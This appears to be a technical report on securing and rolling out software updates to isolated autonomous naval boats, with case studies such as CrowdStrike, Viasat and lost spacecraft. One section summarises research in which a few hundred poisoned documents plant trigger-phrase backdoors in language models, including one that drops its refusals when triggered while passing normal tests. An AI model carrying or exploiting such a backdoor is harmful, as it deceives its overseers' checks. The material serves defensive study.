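An enemy can repaint ships, build new decoys and change tactics within days, and a model that was accurate last month may miss these changes. Every day that engineers spend testing an update is another day that the fleet operates with the old flaws. In a presentation, DOT&E (2024) said that the advantage in future wars will go to the side that can fix and improve its software "most rapidly & reliably". The Navy's Project AMMO shows that models can be updated rapidly, but not how reliable the new models are.

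The case for delay is stronger for an isolated fleet than for a connected one, because a bad update stays in use longer. The forty boats in the earlier example each make contact every thirty days. If engineers test for ten more days, the fleet spends 40 × 10 = 400 extra vessel-days with the old flaw. If they skip this testing and send a bad update, the first boat to install it can't report the problem for thirty days, by which time all forty have it. Even if engineers replace the update at each boat's next contact, the fleet will spend 40 × 30 = 1,200 vessel-days with the new flaw.

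If the two flaws are equally harmful, the extra testing is worthwhile only if it has at least a one-in-three chance of catching a bad update that would otherwise go out. If the chance is one in ten, the new flaw has to be more than three times as harmful as the old one to justify the testing. This could easily be true if the old model merely fails to recognise a new frigate and the new one might attack hospital ships. If the old model is the one attacking hospital ships, delaying the update is hard to defend. A staged rollout, which sends the update to a few boats first, would reduce the harm from a bad update but take longer to reach the whole fleet.

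Engineers can avoid part of this choice by treating restrictions differently from new abilities. If they leave the model unchanged and raise its attack threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, the boat can attack only objects that it could already attack, so the change can't create a new mistaken attack. They could send that setting the same day and take longer to test the retrained model. Retraining the model to be more cautious would not give the same guarantee, because it changes the weights and could raise the score of an object that nobody tested.

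## Protecting updates and design files from tampering

Tests ashore protect a boat only if it installs the file that engineers tested. An enemy who could replace that file, or get the boat to accept an old one, might disable or misdirect the fleet without going near it. No crew is aboard to notice a bad file, so the boat has to check every update itself.

### Four questions before installing

A boat should install an update only if it can answer all four of these questions.

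| Question | What the boat checks | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | A signature from a key that the boat trusts | An enemy installs its own software |
| Is it unaltered? | The file matches the signed fingerprint | Someone changes the file on the way, or a weak link corrupts it |
| Is it current? | The version number and expiry date | An enemy resends a genuine old version with a known flaw |
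| Is it meant for this unit? | The hardware type and the boat's identifier | A boat installs a model made for a different sonar |

A digital signature answers the first two. The sender holds a secret number, the private key, and the boat stores a matching public key. A program reduces the update to a short fingerprint, or hash, which changes if any character of the file changes. The sender signs the hash with the private key, and the boat uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. The public key can't produce signatures, so an enemy who captures one boat can't use its key to sign false updates for the others.

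A valid signature shows that an update is genuine, but not that it is current. Last year's model still has a valid signature, even if engineers have since found that it mistakes hospital ships for warships. The boat therefore has to record which version it has and reject anything older.

An enemy could also keep showing the boat only files that it has already seen, so that headquarters appears to have nothing new to send. The designers of The Update Framework, a set of rules and free software for securing updates, call this an indefinite freeze attack. Headquarters can expose the attack by signing a statement of the latest version every day and making each statement expire after one day. A boat that receives only an expired statement can then tell that something is wrong.

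### Dividing the power to sign

If one key signs everything, whoever steals it controls the fleet's software. The framework therefore divides signing among four roles, as The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains:

- Root lists the keys that each role may use, and how many of them must sign.
- Targets lists the update files, with the hash and size of each.
- Snapshot lists the current version of every targets list, so that nobody can combine lists from different dates.
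- Timestamp identifies the current snapshot. It expires quickly, and a computer signs a new one at regular intervals.

The timestamp key has to be on a connected computer, which makes it the easiest to steal. A thief who had only that key could hide new updates from the boats but couldn't sign a false one. People can keep the other keys offline, for example on a device in a safe. On a slow link, the boat can save battery by stopping any download that exceeds the listed file size.

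The most important roles require signatures from several keys. Uptane, a version of the framework for road vehicles, suggests that at least five of eight administrators sign each root record. Suppose each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. If the root role had a single key, a thief would have the same 5 per cent chance of taking it over. With eight keys and independent thefts, the chance that five or more are stolen is about 1 in 65,000. The administrators can also lose three keys and still sign. But the calculation fails if all eight keys are in the same building or on devices with the same flaw, because the thefts would no longer be independent.

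Uptane's main addition is a second source of approval, so each update is covered by two collections of signed records. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems could either tailor updates to each vehicle or withstand a break-in, but not both. Tailoring needs a computer that can sign instructions at any moment, and an intruder on that computer can sign them too. In Uptane, people with offline keys approve the files in the image repository, perhaps once a month. An automated system, the director, chooses which of those files each vehicle should install and signs its choices with online keys. The vehicle installs a file only if the records from the image repository and the director match.

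An intruder who controls the director still can't introduce new software, but may be able to combine genuine files in ways that nobody tested. On a boat, the intruder could pair a new recognition model with the attack threshold that testers set for the old one. A navy could prevent this by using the offline keys to sign the model and its threshold as one package.

These protections depend on every computer in the vehicle making both checks. Uptane lets weaker computers check only the director's signature. According to its guidance, someone with the director's key and access to the vehicle's internal network could install malicious software on those computers. They also have no secure way to replace a stolen key remotely. The computer that controls a boat's weapons should therefore make both checks, even if this requires a better processor.

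The guidance also describes two arrangements for fleets such as the military's. In one, the fleet's owner runs the director and the manufacturer approves the files. In the other, the manufacturer runs a second director, and both directors must agree. The second arrangement protects against a break-in at either director, but a disagreement or a broken connection between the two could delay an urgent fix. For boats that make contact once a month, a delay of a few hours could mean waiting another month for the fix.

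### A boat that returns after ninety days

Uptane suggests that the director's short-lived records expire after about a day and root records after about a year. If a boat has been out of contact for 90 days, its short-lived records expired almost three months ago. If it lost contact at a random point in the root record's year, there is about a one-in-four chance that the root record has expired too. Headquarters may also have withdrawn some of the keys that the boat still trusts.

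The boat needs the right time to tell whether a record has expired. It will refuse valid records if its clock is too far ahead and treat old ones as current if the clock is too far behind. As with the clocks that end a boat's authority, the main dangers are loss of power and false satellite signals, not ordinary clock error. Uptane's guidance advises against using civilian GPS as the time source.

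A safer way for a boat to learn the time is to ask a trusted server. The boat sends a random number, and the server signs a reply that contains both the number and the time. An enemy can't pass off an old recording as the reply, because it would contain the wrong number. A boat under radio silence can't ask, but from a signed and dated broadcast it can learn that the present is no earlier than that date, though not how much later it might be. If its own clock has run without interruption, the boat can refuse a broadcast time that differs from the clock by more than a few minutes.

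Next, the boat has to find out which keys are still valid. In Uptane, as in the original framework, the root role withdraws old keys and distributes new ones. The boat works through every root record it missed, in order, and accepts each one only if it is signed by enough of the keys named in the previous record and enough of those named in the new one. Intermediate records may have expired, as long as the last one is in date. A boat that missed three key changes can therefore catch up within minutes, without anyone visiting it.

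It then fetches the new short-lived records. It shouldn't discard the old ones first, because their version numbers are its only protection against even older files. VMware describes a test that checks that the framework's software still uses an expired timestamp record to refuse earlier versions.

The chain can fail if headquarters replaces stolen keys while a boat is out of contact. Suppose a thief steals the online keys on day 20 and headquarters replaces them on day 30. If the thief reaches the boat on day 90, before headquarters does, and blocks the new root record, the boat's old root record still lists the stolen keys as valid. If that record expires after one year, the boat could accept the thief's instructions for months.

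A fleet that expects long silences could shorten the life of its root records to, say, 60 days. On day 90 the boat's list of keys would already have expired, and the boat would accept nothing until it received a new list signed with the offline keys, which the thief doesn't have. But at least five administrators would have to sign a new record every few weeks, even when nothing had changed.

### Refusing, trusting or visiting

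Designers could avoid the catch-up procedure with a simpler rule. The most cautious rule would have the boat refuse every remote update after a long silence. This would block false updates, but also real ones that fix the boat's flaws. An enemy could exploit the rule by jamming a boat until it stops accepting updates, after which headquarters couldn't repair it remotely even over a perfect link.

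The opposite rule is to accept anything signed with the keys that the boat trusted when it left. Headquarters could then update the boat at once, but so could anyone who had stolen enough of those keys, even if headquarters had withdrawn them weeks earlier. Because the whole fleet trusts the same keys, the thief could attack every boat that hadn't yet received notice of the withdrawal.

The third rule requires a technician to connect to the boat in person. Uptane's guidance recommends this for cars after a serious key theft, partly because it is hard to confirm that a compromised computer has installed a remote repair unless it contains trusted hardware, such as a chip that protects its keys. Car owners can drive to a dealer, but a support ship might have to visit the boats. If it could reach two a week, visiting forty would take 20 weeks, and the fleet would spend about 2,900 vessel-days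 with a known flaw, almost five times the 600 in the earlier example of remote updates. The visits might also reveal where the boats are, and the technician's laptop could carry the false update.

The catch-up procedure seems better than any of these for routine returns. Physical contact is justified when someone may have stolen enough of the offline root keys to sign a false chain, or when an enemy may have boarded the boat, because the boat can't safely resolve either problem by radio.

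Designers can also set different standards for different messages. The boat could accept restrictions more readily than new permissions, as with changes to the runtime monitor, so it could obey an order to hold fire even when its information about whom to trust is old. It should demand the full chain before it installs software, and keep its weapon disabled during the installation. Renewing its authority to fire should then require a different set of keys, so that a thief who can change the software can't also give the boat permission to fire. Orders to move need more care, because an enemy could use a forged recall to lead the boat into a trap.

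### The attack on Viasat's modems

An attacker who can send a device ordinary management commands may not need a false update. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, someone disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

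The attacker entered the network's management system through a badly configured VPN meant for authorised users, then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting key data in their memory. The number of modems online declined gradually at first, and then large numbers across Europe dropped off the network within about 45 minutes. Viasat found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with the modems' software files or used the normal update process.

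Aerospace America's *Stay Up to Date* reports that two outside investigations, by a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and by the researcher Ruben Santamarta, agree with Viasat about how the attacker got in. BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* reports that the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States attributed the attack to Russia. It also notes that Viasat's public account omits the logs and other details of a full forensic report. The security company SentinelOne later analysed a modem-wiping program and reported that Viasat had confirmed the program was consistent with the attack.

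If Viasat's account is right, better signatures on updates would not have prevented the damage. A boat should apply the same four checks to any command that can erase its memory or change its settings. It could also require a second signature, from an offline key, for the most destructive commands. The boat itself has to enforce that rule, because an intruder in the management system could switch off a safeguard that exists only there.

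A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because remote updates couldn't restore service quickly enough for many customers. A boat at sea can't wait for a new modem, so it needs a copy of its basic software that no remote command can erase, and a way to restart from that copy after a long time without contact. A command-loss timer like those on spacecraft could trigger the restart.

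### Altered designs for printed parts

A support ship might carry a 3D printer to make spare parts for the fleet. If someone altered the design file for a propeller, every boat fitted with a propeller printed from that file could have the same hidden weakness.

In *dr0wned* (2017), Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues demonstrated the danger on a small four-rotor drone. They altered the design file for a replacement propeller in a way that a simple visual inspection wouldn't reveal, then printed and fitted the propeller. The drone flew normally for 1 minute 43 seconds, until the propeller broke during a rapid climb. The fall destroyed the camera and one motor and cracked the casing. With four propellers from the original file, the drone had flown for more than five minutes without trouble.

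In bench tests, a propeller made from the original design file ran for more than five minutes at over 15,000 revolutions a minute, while an altered one broke after about ten seconds at roughly 10,500. A workshop could catch some altered parts by running them at full load before use. It could also weigh them and scan them with ultrasound, since hidden gaps change a part's weight and structure. But a part an enemy designed to fail after two months could pass a short test and break at sea.

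Belikovetsky and colleagues used a desktop 3D printer and assumed that its owner rarely updated his computer. They argue that similar sabotage is possible on industrial machines that print metal parts, but they didn't test one. An official audit gives reason to doubt that military workshops are better protected.

The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Cybersecurity of Department of Defense Additive Manufacturing Systems* (2021) examined 73 printers and 46 computers at five military sites. Of the computers, 35 had outdated operating systems and 32 were not regularly scanned for security weaknesses. Staff had not properly labelled, tracked or secured the memory sticks and other portable storage they used with 18 computers and 27 printers. None of the systems had the formal security approval the Pentagon requires before use.

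This happened because staff thought of the printers as "tools", like milling or welding machines, and didn't realise that the rules for computers applied. Officials also wrongly classified the printers as stand-alone systems, even though some people connected them to networks or moved files to them on portable storage.

The auditors didn't choose the five sites as a statistical sample, and the pandemic forced them to drop four others, so the proportions may not hold across the military. They looked for weak protection rather than altered parts, so their figures don't show that anyone had tampered with a design. Officials agreed to make the recommended changes, and some sites had begun making them before DoD OIG published the audit.

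A signature protects a design file only until the last time the signature is checked. Before printing, a computer converts the design into instructions for each layer, and an intruder on that computer could change the instructions after the check. The safest arrangement is to sign the instructions and have the printer check the signature. The workshop should also record which file produced each part, so that engineers know which boats to recall if they later find an altered file.

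### Why a signed model can still be dangerous

A signature shows who approved a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the model behaves. If someone tampered with the training data beforehand, engineers will unknowingly sign a harmful model, and every boat will accept it because the signature is valid.

A small amount of bad data can be enough to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 reliably worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models,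 those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a trigger. The trigger worked about as often with 100,000 clean examples in the training data as with 1,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and scored about the same as a clean model on standard tests. Engineers who test a model's behaviour before sending an update could therefore miss the fault unless their tests happened to include the trigger.

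If the number of poisoned documents stays constant, spot checks become less useful as the dataset grows. Suppose a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents and reviewers can read 10,000 documents in total. If the dataset has one million documents, they have a 92 per cent chance of reading at least one poisoned document. If it has 100 million, the chance is about 2.5 per cent. In either case, they would still have to recognise the document as poisoned.

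The experiments covered only a few simple behaviours. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the trigger in some runs, and the researchers didn't test whether a fault from early training would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. They also studied language models, so the figure of 250 is a poor guide to how many false sonar recordings would corrupt a mine-hunting model. The results may still be a reason for a navy not to assume that a large dataset makes a few bad examples harmless.

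Engineers can extend signing to the training data. Uptane's guidance recommends considering in-toto, in which each person or program that handles the software signs a record of what went in and what came out. A navy could do the same for each batch of recordings, label file and training run. If it later found that one contractor's labels were false, it could trace which models had used them. A dishonest contractor could still sign false labels, because the records would prove only who did each step.

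They would also miss false data that enters through a boat's own sensors. If boats send home unusual images for retraining, an enemy could put misleading objects in their path, and the recordings would be technically authentic. The people who label the images would need evidence from another source, such as a diver's inspection or a different sensor, before they taught the fleet that an object was harmless.

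## Delivering updates to a fleet that is only partly in contact

A boat can verify that an update is genuine before installing it, but the update may still fail once it is running. Companies that update millions of phones and computers limit the damage with a staged rollout, in which they update a few units first and continue only if those keep working. This method needs many units that report back quickly, but a fleet of isolated boats is small and slow to report.

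### Installing an update and keeping a way back

Engineers first choose which boats will try the update. Boats near port are the safest choice because a tug can fetch them if the update fails. But they have clean hulls, good links and quiet waters, so a trial on them is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears after two months at sea. A sensible trial might start near port, then add a few boats on distant patrol, with at least one of each hardware type.

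Each trial boat then downloads the update. A 50-megabyte model takes about seven minutes at one megabit a second, but almost two days at 2,400 bits a second, the speed of an older satellite phone. The boat may need several contacts to receive the whole file, so at each contact it should resume the download from where it stopped.

The boat stores the file in a second memory area and leaves the version it is running untouched. Once it has received and verified the complete file, the boat waits until it is clear of other ships, disables its weapon and restarts from the second area. A small start-up program, which no update can change, chooses between the two areas. Before it starts the new version, it records that this version is on trial. If the new version crashes or freezes, a hardware timer restarts the computer, and the start-up program finds the record and loads the old version without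 needing a message from headquarters.

Software can start normally and still be faulty, so the boat runs health checks before it makes the update permanent. It can check that every sensor is producing readings, that the runtime monitor responds, and that the new model produces the expected outputs on a few dozen stored images. It should also exchange a message with headquarters using the new software.

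The message check is awkward for a boat that often has no link. If the boat rolls back whenever it can't reach headquarters, a jammer can make it reject good updates, but if it skips the check, it may keep an update that has broken its radio. The boat can mostly avoid both problems by installing during a contact, while the link is working, and rolling back unless headquarters confirms the update within, say, fifteen minutes. Engineers take the same precaution when they change the settings of a distant router. If a jammer cuts the link during those fifteen minutes, the boat rolls back and can try again at the next contact without downloading the file again.

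A boat must refuse old software versions so that an enemy can't resend a flawed one, but this rule conflicts with rolling back a failed update. The boat should therefore raise its minimum accepted version only after the new version has passed its checks. It also needs a copy of its maps and logs from before the update, because the new version may have rewritten them in a format the old one can't read. Rollback can't undo an attack the boat has carried out, so its weapon should stay disabled until the checks are complete.

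If the trial boats stay healthy, engineers widen the release in steps, perhaps from four boats to twelve and then to all forty.

### What a small trial can catch

Suppose an update contains a fault that affects each boat with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others. A trial of n boats misses the fault with probability 0.99ⁿ. To catch it 95 per cent of the time, engineers need

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, or 299 boats

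If an update causes a fault in 1 boat in 100, a navy would have to try it on 299 boats to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Few navies will have that many boats of one type, and a trial on ten would catch the fault only about 10 per cent of the time. This is the same calculation as the zero-failure bound, with boats in place of running hours.

| Share of boats the fault affects | Trial boats needed to catch it 95% of the time | Chance that ten trial boats catch it | Average number affected in a fleet of forty |
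|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99.9% | 20 |
| 10% | 29 | 65% | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1% | 0.04 |

The last column is somewhat reassuring, because a fault too rare for a small fleet to detect will also disable few of its boats. That is good enough for a fault that stops an engine, but a fault that makes a boat attack a hospital ship would be a disaster even if it happened only once.

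The calculation also assumes that the fault occurs at random. Suppose instead that an update fails whenever the water is colder than 4°C. It would work on all ten trial boats near Hawaii, then fail on every boat in the Arctic. Testing more boats near Hawaii wouldn't reveal the fault, so engineers should vary the trial conditions before adding more boats.

A navy can afford far more computers than boats, so engineers could set up 299 copies of the boat's computer on shore, install the update on all of them, and feed each one recordings from a different voyage. This would probably catch a software fault that affects one computer in a hundred, but not problems caused by salt, wear or fouled sensors.

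### Waiting for the trial boats to report

In the earlier fleet of forty boats, each boat makes contact every thirty days, so one boat makes contact every 18 hours. If engineers send a fix to each boat at its next contact, the boats carry the flaw for a total of about 600 vessel-days.

Suppose they try the fix on four boats first, with contact dates spread over the month. The last of the four installs it around day 30 and reports back around day 60. The other 36 boats then wait for their next contacts, so they get the fix after about 75 days on average. The fleet spends about 2,800 vessel-days with the flaw, more than four times as many as without the trial.

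Engineers can save much of that time by choosing the four boats that are due to call first. All four install the fix by day 3 and report back by day 33, just before the fifth boat makes its second call. The total falls to about 1,700 vessel-days. This is still about 1,100 more than if every boat received the fix at its first call, but a bad update reaches four boats instead of forty.

When a trial boat misses a scheduled call, it is hard to tell whether the update caused the silence. Boats go silent for many reasons, whereas a company updating office computers can treat sudden silence as a sign of failure. If each boat independently misses 10 per cent of its calls anyway, at least one of four trial boats will be silent 34 per cent of the time even when the update is fine. Stopping the release whenever a trial boat is silent would therefore delay about a third of good updates, but ignoring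 silence would mean missing any fault that breaks the radio.

Engineers can compare each trial boat with a boat in the same waters that still has the old version. If both are silent, jamming is the likely cause. If only the updated boat is silent, the update is more suspect, although one boat is weak evidence. It would also help if each trial boat reported that it was working properly, using a few bytes sent one day after installing the update. For faults that appear quickly, this would cut the wait from a month to a day, but the transmission could give away the boat's position.

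### One faulty file on millions of computers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file crashed over 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number at more than 8 million and reports that the machines went into reboot loops, in which a computer crashes each time it restarts.

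CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input. The file contained rules for recognising attacks. One type of rule was defined with 21 inputs, but the program that applied the rules received only 20. For months this did no harm, because every rule of that type accepted any value for input 21, so the program never looked it up. One of the new rules on July 19 required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input, ran past the end of its data and crashed the computer.

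CrowdStrike found six points at which it could have prevented this. Its build tools didn't compare the two counts, and the program didn't check whether it was reading past the end. The tests all used the "any value" setting for input 21. The tool that validated new files was built on the wrong assumption that the program would receive 21 inputs, and nobody ran the new rules in the actual program before release. CrowdStrike also sent the file out without a staged rollout.

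A staged rollout alone would probably have prevented most of the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty file. The fault affected nearly every Windows machine that received the file and had a recent version of the software, so a trial on a handful of computers should have revealed it within minutes. Small trials are very good at finding faults this widespread, though they often miss rare ones. CrowdStrike has since added a trial stage, after which it releases files to successively larger groups and waits after each. Customers can now also choose when and where to install these files.

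CrowdStrike describes the file as configuration data, not code, and tested it much less than its software releases. A navy that made the same distinction might release software in stages but send maps, target lists and thresholds to every boat at once. Even a stricter attack threshold, which can't by itself cause a new mistaken attack, could crash a boat's computer if someone enters it in the wrong format. An urgent restriction therefore still needs to be tested ashore on a real boat's computer, which takes minutes.

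CrowdStrike withdrew the file in about an hour and a half, but this didn't help the machines that had already crashed. Falcon loads early in start-up, so many computers failed before they could download a correction, and technicians had to repair them in person. By July 29, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online. A fleet at sea has no spare technicians, so a similar file could leave it adrift for months.

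### Errors that stay hidden for weeks

Spacecraft provide the longest record of remote changes to machines that nobody can visit. In five well-documented cases, an error in an upload cut off contact with a spacecraft or destroyed it, and the time before anyone noticed varied widely.

| Spacecraft | Upload | First sign of trouble | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viking 1, a lander on Mars | November 19, 1982 | It did not transmit as expected | Within a day |
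| Phobos 1, on its way to Mars | August 29–30, 1988 | Missed contact on September 2 | 3 or 4 days |
| Mars Global Surveyor, in orbit around Mars | June 2006 | Alarms on November 2 | 5 months |
| Hitomi, a telescope in orbit around Earth | February 28, 2016 | Rapid spin on March 26 | 27 days |
| Voyager 2, beyond the planets | July 21, 2023 | Antenna turned away from Earth | None once the commands took effect |

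The Mars Global Surveyor error came from an attempt to correct a harmless difference between the orbiter's two redundant control systems, which were supposed to hold identical settings. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) explains that in September 2005 operators updated the setting for the antenna's emergency direction at different times on the two systems and with slightly different precision. When they later found the mismatch in a memory readout, they sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses. The correction removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the emergency antenna direction.

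Nothing went wrong until November 2, 2006, when a command drove a solar panel against its stop. The orbiter's software registered the panel as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency position, which exposed a battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the software wrongly treated this as overcharging and stopped charging it. Meanwhile the antenna pointed away from Earth, so controllers couldn't see the problem or correct it. The batteries probably ran out within 12 hours, ending a ten-year mission.

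NASA's review board found that the operators had followed their procedures, which were inadequate. If they had read out the memory a second time after the June correction and compared it line by line with the intended settings, they would probably have found the error with months left to fix it.

Hitomi's operators had to change the satellite's thruster settings after it extended a long arm, which altered its balance. According to the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, an employee of a support company copied numbers from one program to another without changing the negative ones to positive. He had never done the task before and had no manual. He asked a colleague to run the simulator but did not explain that the new settings needed checking. Nobody checked them, and JAXA ordered the upload without noticing.

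The wrong thruster settings had no effect for 27 days because Hitomi normally controlled its direction with spinning wheels. On March 26 the satellite wrongly calculated that it was rotating and, in trying to correct this, began to rotate. As the wheels neared their limit, its software switched to a safe mode that used the thrusters. With the wrong settings, the thrusters sped up the spin until the solar panels broke off. JAXA later ran the same settings in a simulator, and the simulated satellite also spun faster, so this check would very likely have saved the real satellite if it had not been skipped.

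Both errors were in settings that the spacecraft used only in an emergency, so no amount of normal operation would have tested them. The emergency that exposed them left no time to correct them. A thirty-day trial would have been long enough to catch Hitomi's error only because an unrelated fault happened to trigger its safe mode on day 27.

A boat's lost-link program may not run for months after an update, so testers should trigger it on purpose after every update, first in a simulator with the exact files and then by cutting the link to a trial boat near port. They should do the same for the program that disables the weapon. Each boat could also send home a fingerprint of every memory area, including the settings that the update wasn't supposed to touch. A fingerprint is only a few dozen bytes, so this would be practical even over a slow link.

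### Updates that destroy the link

An upload to Viking 1 destroyed the means of correcting it. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that by early 1982 three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity, so engineers designed a new charging routine. On November 19 they sent it to the lander, where it overwrote the numbers that kept the antenna pointing at Earth. One of the two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to that antenna. (NASA elsewhere gives November 11 as the lander's last day of operation, which doesn't fit with the date of the upload in Mudgway's report.)

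Engineers calculated from the faulty numbers where the antenna should now be pointing. For about four months, they tried without success to reach it with a powerful transmitter at moments when it might briefly face Earth.

Ten months earlier, engineers had sent the lander a program that would make it transmit on its own if about two months passed without a command, in case its last receiver failed. According to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), engineers at the NASA laboratory planned to listen for the first automatic transmission on May 5, 1983. But the lander could transmit only through the antenna that the upload had misdirected, so one error disabled both the normal link and its backup, which is called a common-cause failure.

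An automatic return to the previous settings might have saved Viking 1. If the lander had restored the old contents of its memory after a few weeks without a command, its antenna would have pointed at Earth again. The lander's 1970s computer may not have had room for a second copy, but a modern boat's computer has room for one.

Phobos 1, a Soviet probe, lost its link because it lost power. The Space Review, an online magazine, attributes this to one wrong character in an upload, which switched off the system that controlled the probe's direction. The solar panels drifted away from the Sun and the batteries ran down, according to UFRGS, a Brazilian university. *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors*, on jatan.space, explains that the command put the probe in a test mode meant for use on the ground, and that engineers should have removed that code before launch. The software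 also had no safeguard to refuse the command in flight. Either precaution could have saved the probe, as could a rule to turn back towards the Sun whenever its batteries ran low.

Voyager 2 could have recovered from a similar mistake without help, because the faulty commands did not affect its scheduled reset, but controllers regained contact before the reset was due. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reports that they first picked up a faint signal, which showed that the spacecraft was still working. Signals took 18.5 hours each way, so controllers waited 37 hours to learn that their command to turn the antenna had worked.

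No single update should change every route by which headquarters could correct a boat. If a boat has two radios, engineers can update one and leave the other on its old software until the first has worked for a month. A command-loss timer that restarts the boat from its protected software should also restore the last settings that worked, because switching to spare equipment does not help if the update has damaged a setting that the main and spare equipment share.

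The Phobos case also shows that the link depends on more than the radio. An update to a boat's battery controls could drain the power its transmitter needs. On an underwater vehicle, an update to the depth controls could keep it from surfacing to make contact. Many such vehicles carry a weight they can drop to surface in an emergency, and designers could connect its release to a separate timer. Surfacing would expose the vehicle and might lead to its capture, so the timer would have to run longer than the longest silence its commander intended.

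### When only part of a group has the update

Boats that miss an update can also endanger the boats that have it. Suppose ten boats patrol together and share what they see with one another. If six have installed an update and four missed it, 24 of the 45 pairs of boats (6 × 4) are mixed, so more than half the exchanges are between different versions.

To save time on a slow link, the vessels send a number for each type of ship. In the update, engineers added hospital ships to the list as number 7 and moved enemy frigates from 7 to 8.

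| Number sent | Meaning in the old version | Meaning in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Enemy frigate | Hospital ship |
| 8 | Tanker | Enemy frigate |

When an updated vessel reports a hospital ship, the four vessels without the update read the report as an enemy frigate and may attack the ship. When one of those four reports a frigate, the six updated vessels take it for a hospital ship and leave it alone. Each vessel would pass every test on its own, because the fault appears only when vessels running different versions exchange reports.

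Engineers can prevent this mistake by never reusing a number. New types go at the end of the list, and a vessel that receives a number it doesn't recognise must not attack. Each message should also include the version of the list it uses.

Voting can also go wrong. Suppose four vessels run an old model that misses a new enemy frigate and mistakes a certain hospital ship for a warship, while six run an updated model that makes neither error. The group attacks a ship only if at least k vessels identify it as a target. Only the six updated vessels will vote to attack the frigate, so k can be no more than 6. All four old vessels will vote to attack the hospital ship, so k must be at least 5. A threshold of five or six votes therefore avoids both errors.

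With five vessels of each version, no value of k works, since it would have to be at most 5 and at least 6. Until a majority of the group has the update, the commander has to choose between missing the frigate and endangering the hospital ship. This assumes that vessels with the same model always agree, which is only roughly true when they see a ship from different angles. A simpler rule would be to ignore the votes of vessels with the old model.

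An update that redraws the patrol areas causes similar trouble. The six vessels that receive it move and the other four stay where they were, so some areas are left empty and others have two vessels that may mistake each other for intruders.

Engineers could have all ten vessels store the update and start using it together on a set date. Suppose each vessel has a 90 per cent chance of making its monthly contact, independently of the others. The chance that all ten have the update is 35 per cent after one month, 90 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. A date three months away would nearly always avoid a mixed group, but the whole group would keep the old flaws until then. For an urgent fix, it may be better to switch the six over at once and stop the other four from attacking. The four have no record of the update they missed, so they must already carry a rule that makes a vessel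 stop attacking and stop acting on shared reports when it receives messages from a vessel running a newer version.

Updated vessels could also pass the file to their neighbours. The neighbours can check its signature, so they don't have to trust the vessel that delivered it. Sharing updates this way would shorten the time that vessels run different versions, but it could spread a bad update beyond the trial group. Each vessel should therefore pass on only files that headquarters has released to the whole fleet.

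Frequent releases leave more software versions in use at once. If engineers release an update every week and each boat makes contact once a month, about five versions will be in use at any time. Testers would have to check that all ten possible pairings of those versions work together. A navy with slow links may be better off with fewer, larger releases, apart from urgent fixes.

### Bringing a boat back after months of silence

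Suppose a boat contacts headquarters after five months out of contact, having missed four updates. It may be working properly, damaged or captured. Headquarters shouldn't treat this as a routine contact, because the boat's software, maps and orders are all out of date.

Headquarters first checks the boat's identity by sending a random number, which the boat signs with a private key that never leaves a protected chip on board. A correct signature proves that the chip is present, but an enemy who has captured the boat also has the chip. Headquarters should therefore compare the boat's reported track with its fuel use and any sightings. If part of the track is missing near an enemy coast, somebody should inspect the boat before it receives any new files. The boat also has to check headquarters' identity, by catching up on the keys that changed while it was away.

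Until these checks are complete, the boat's weapon stays disabled, and it and the other boats ignore each other's reports. This protects the other boats if it has been captured or still uses the old list of ship types. The only exception should be a basic position signal, so that the boats don't collide.

Engineers should then review the boat's logs before they install anything, since an installation could overwrite the evidence. At 2,400 bits a second, a 50-kilobyte summary takes about three minutes to send, whereas a gigabyte of logs would take 39 days. The summary should show whether the boat fired, how often it restarted, whether its clock jumped and which sensor tests it failed. It should also include the fingerprints of its memory areas, so engineers know what is really on board. Gaps in the log deserve particular attention because they could mean a power failure or an intruder.

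The summary may show that the boat shouldn't be updated. If its batteries are weak, a restart during installation could leave it with no working software. If its pumps are near the end of their life, it may be better to send it home without the update and with its weapon disabled.

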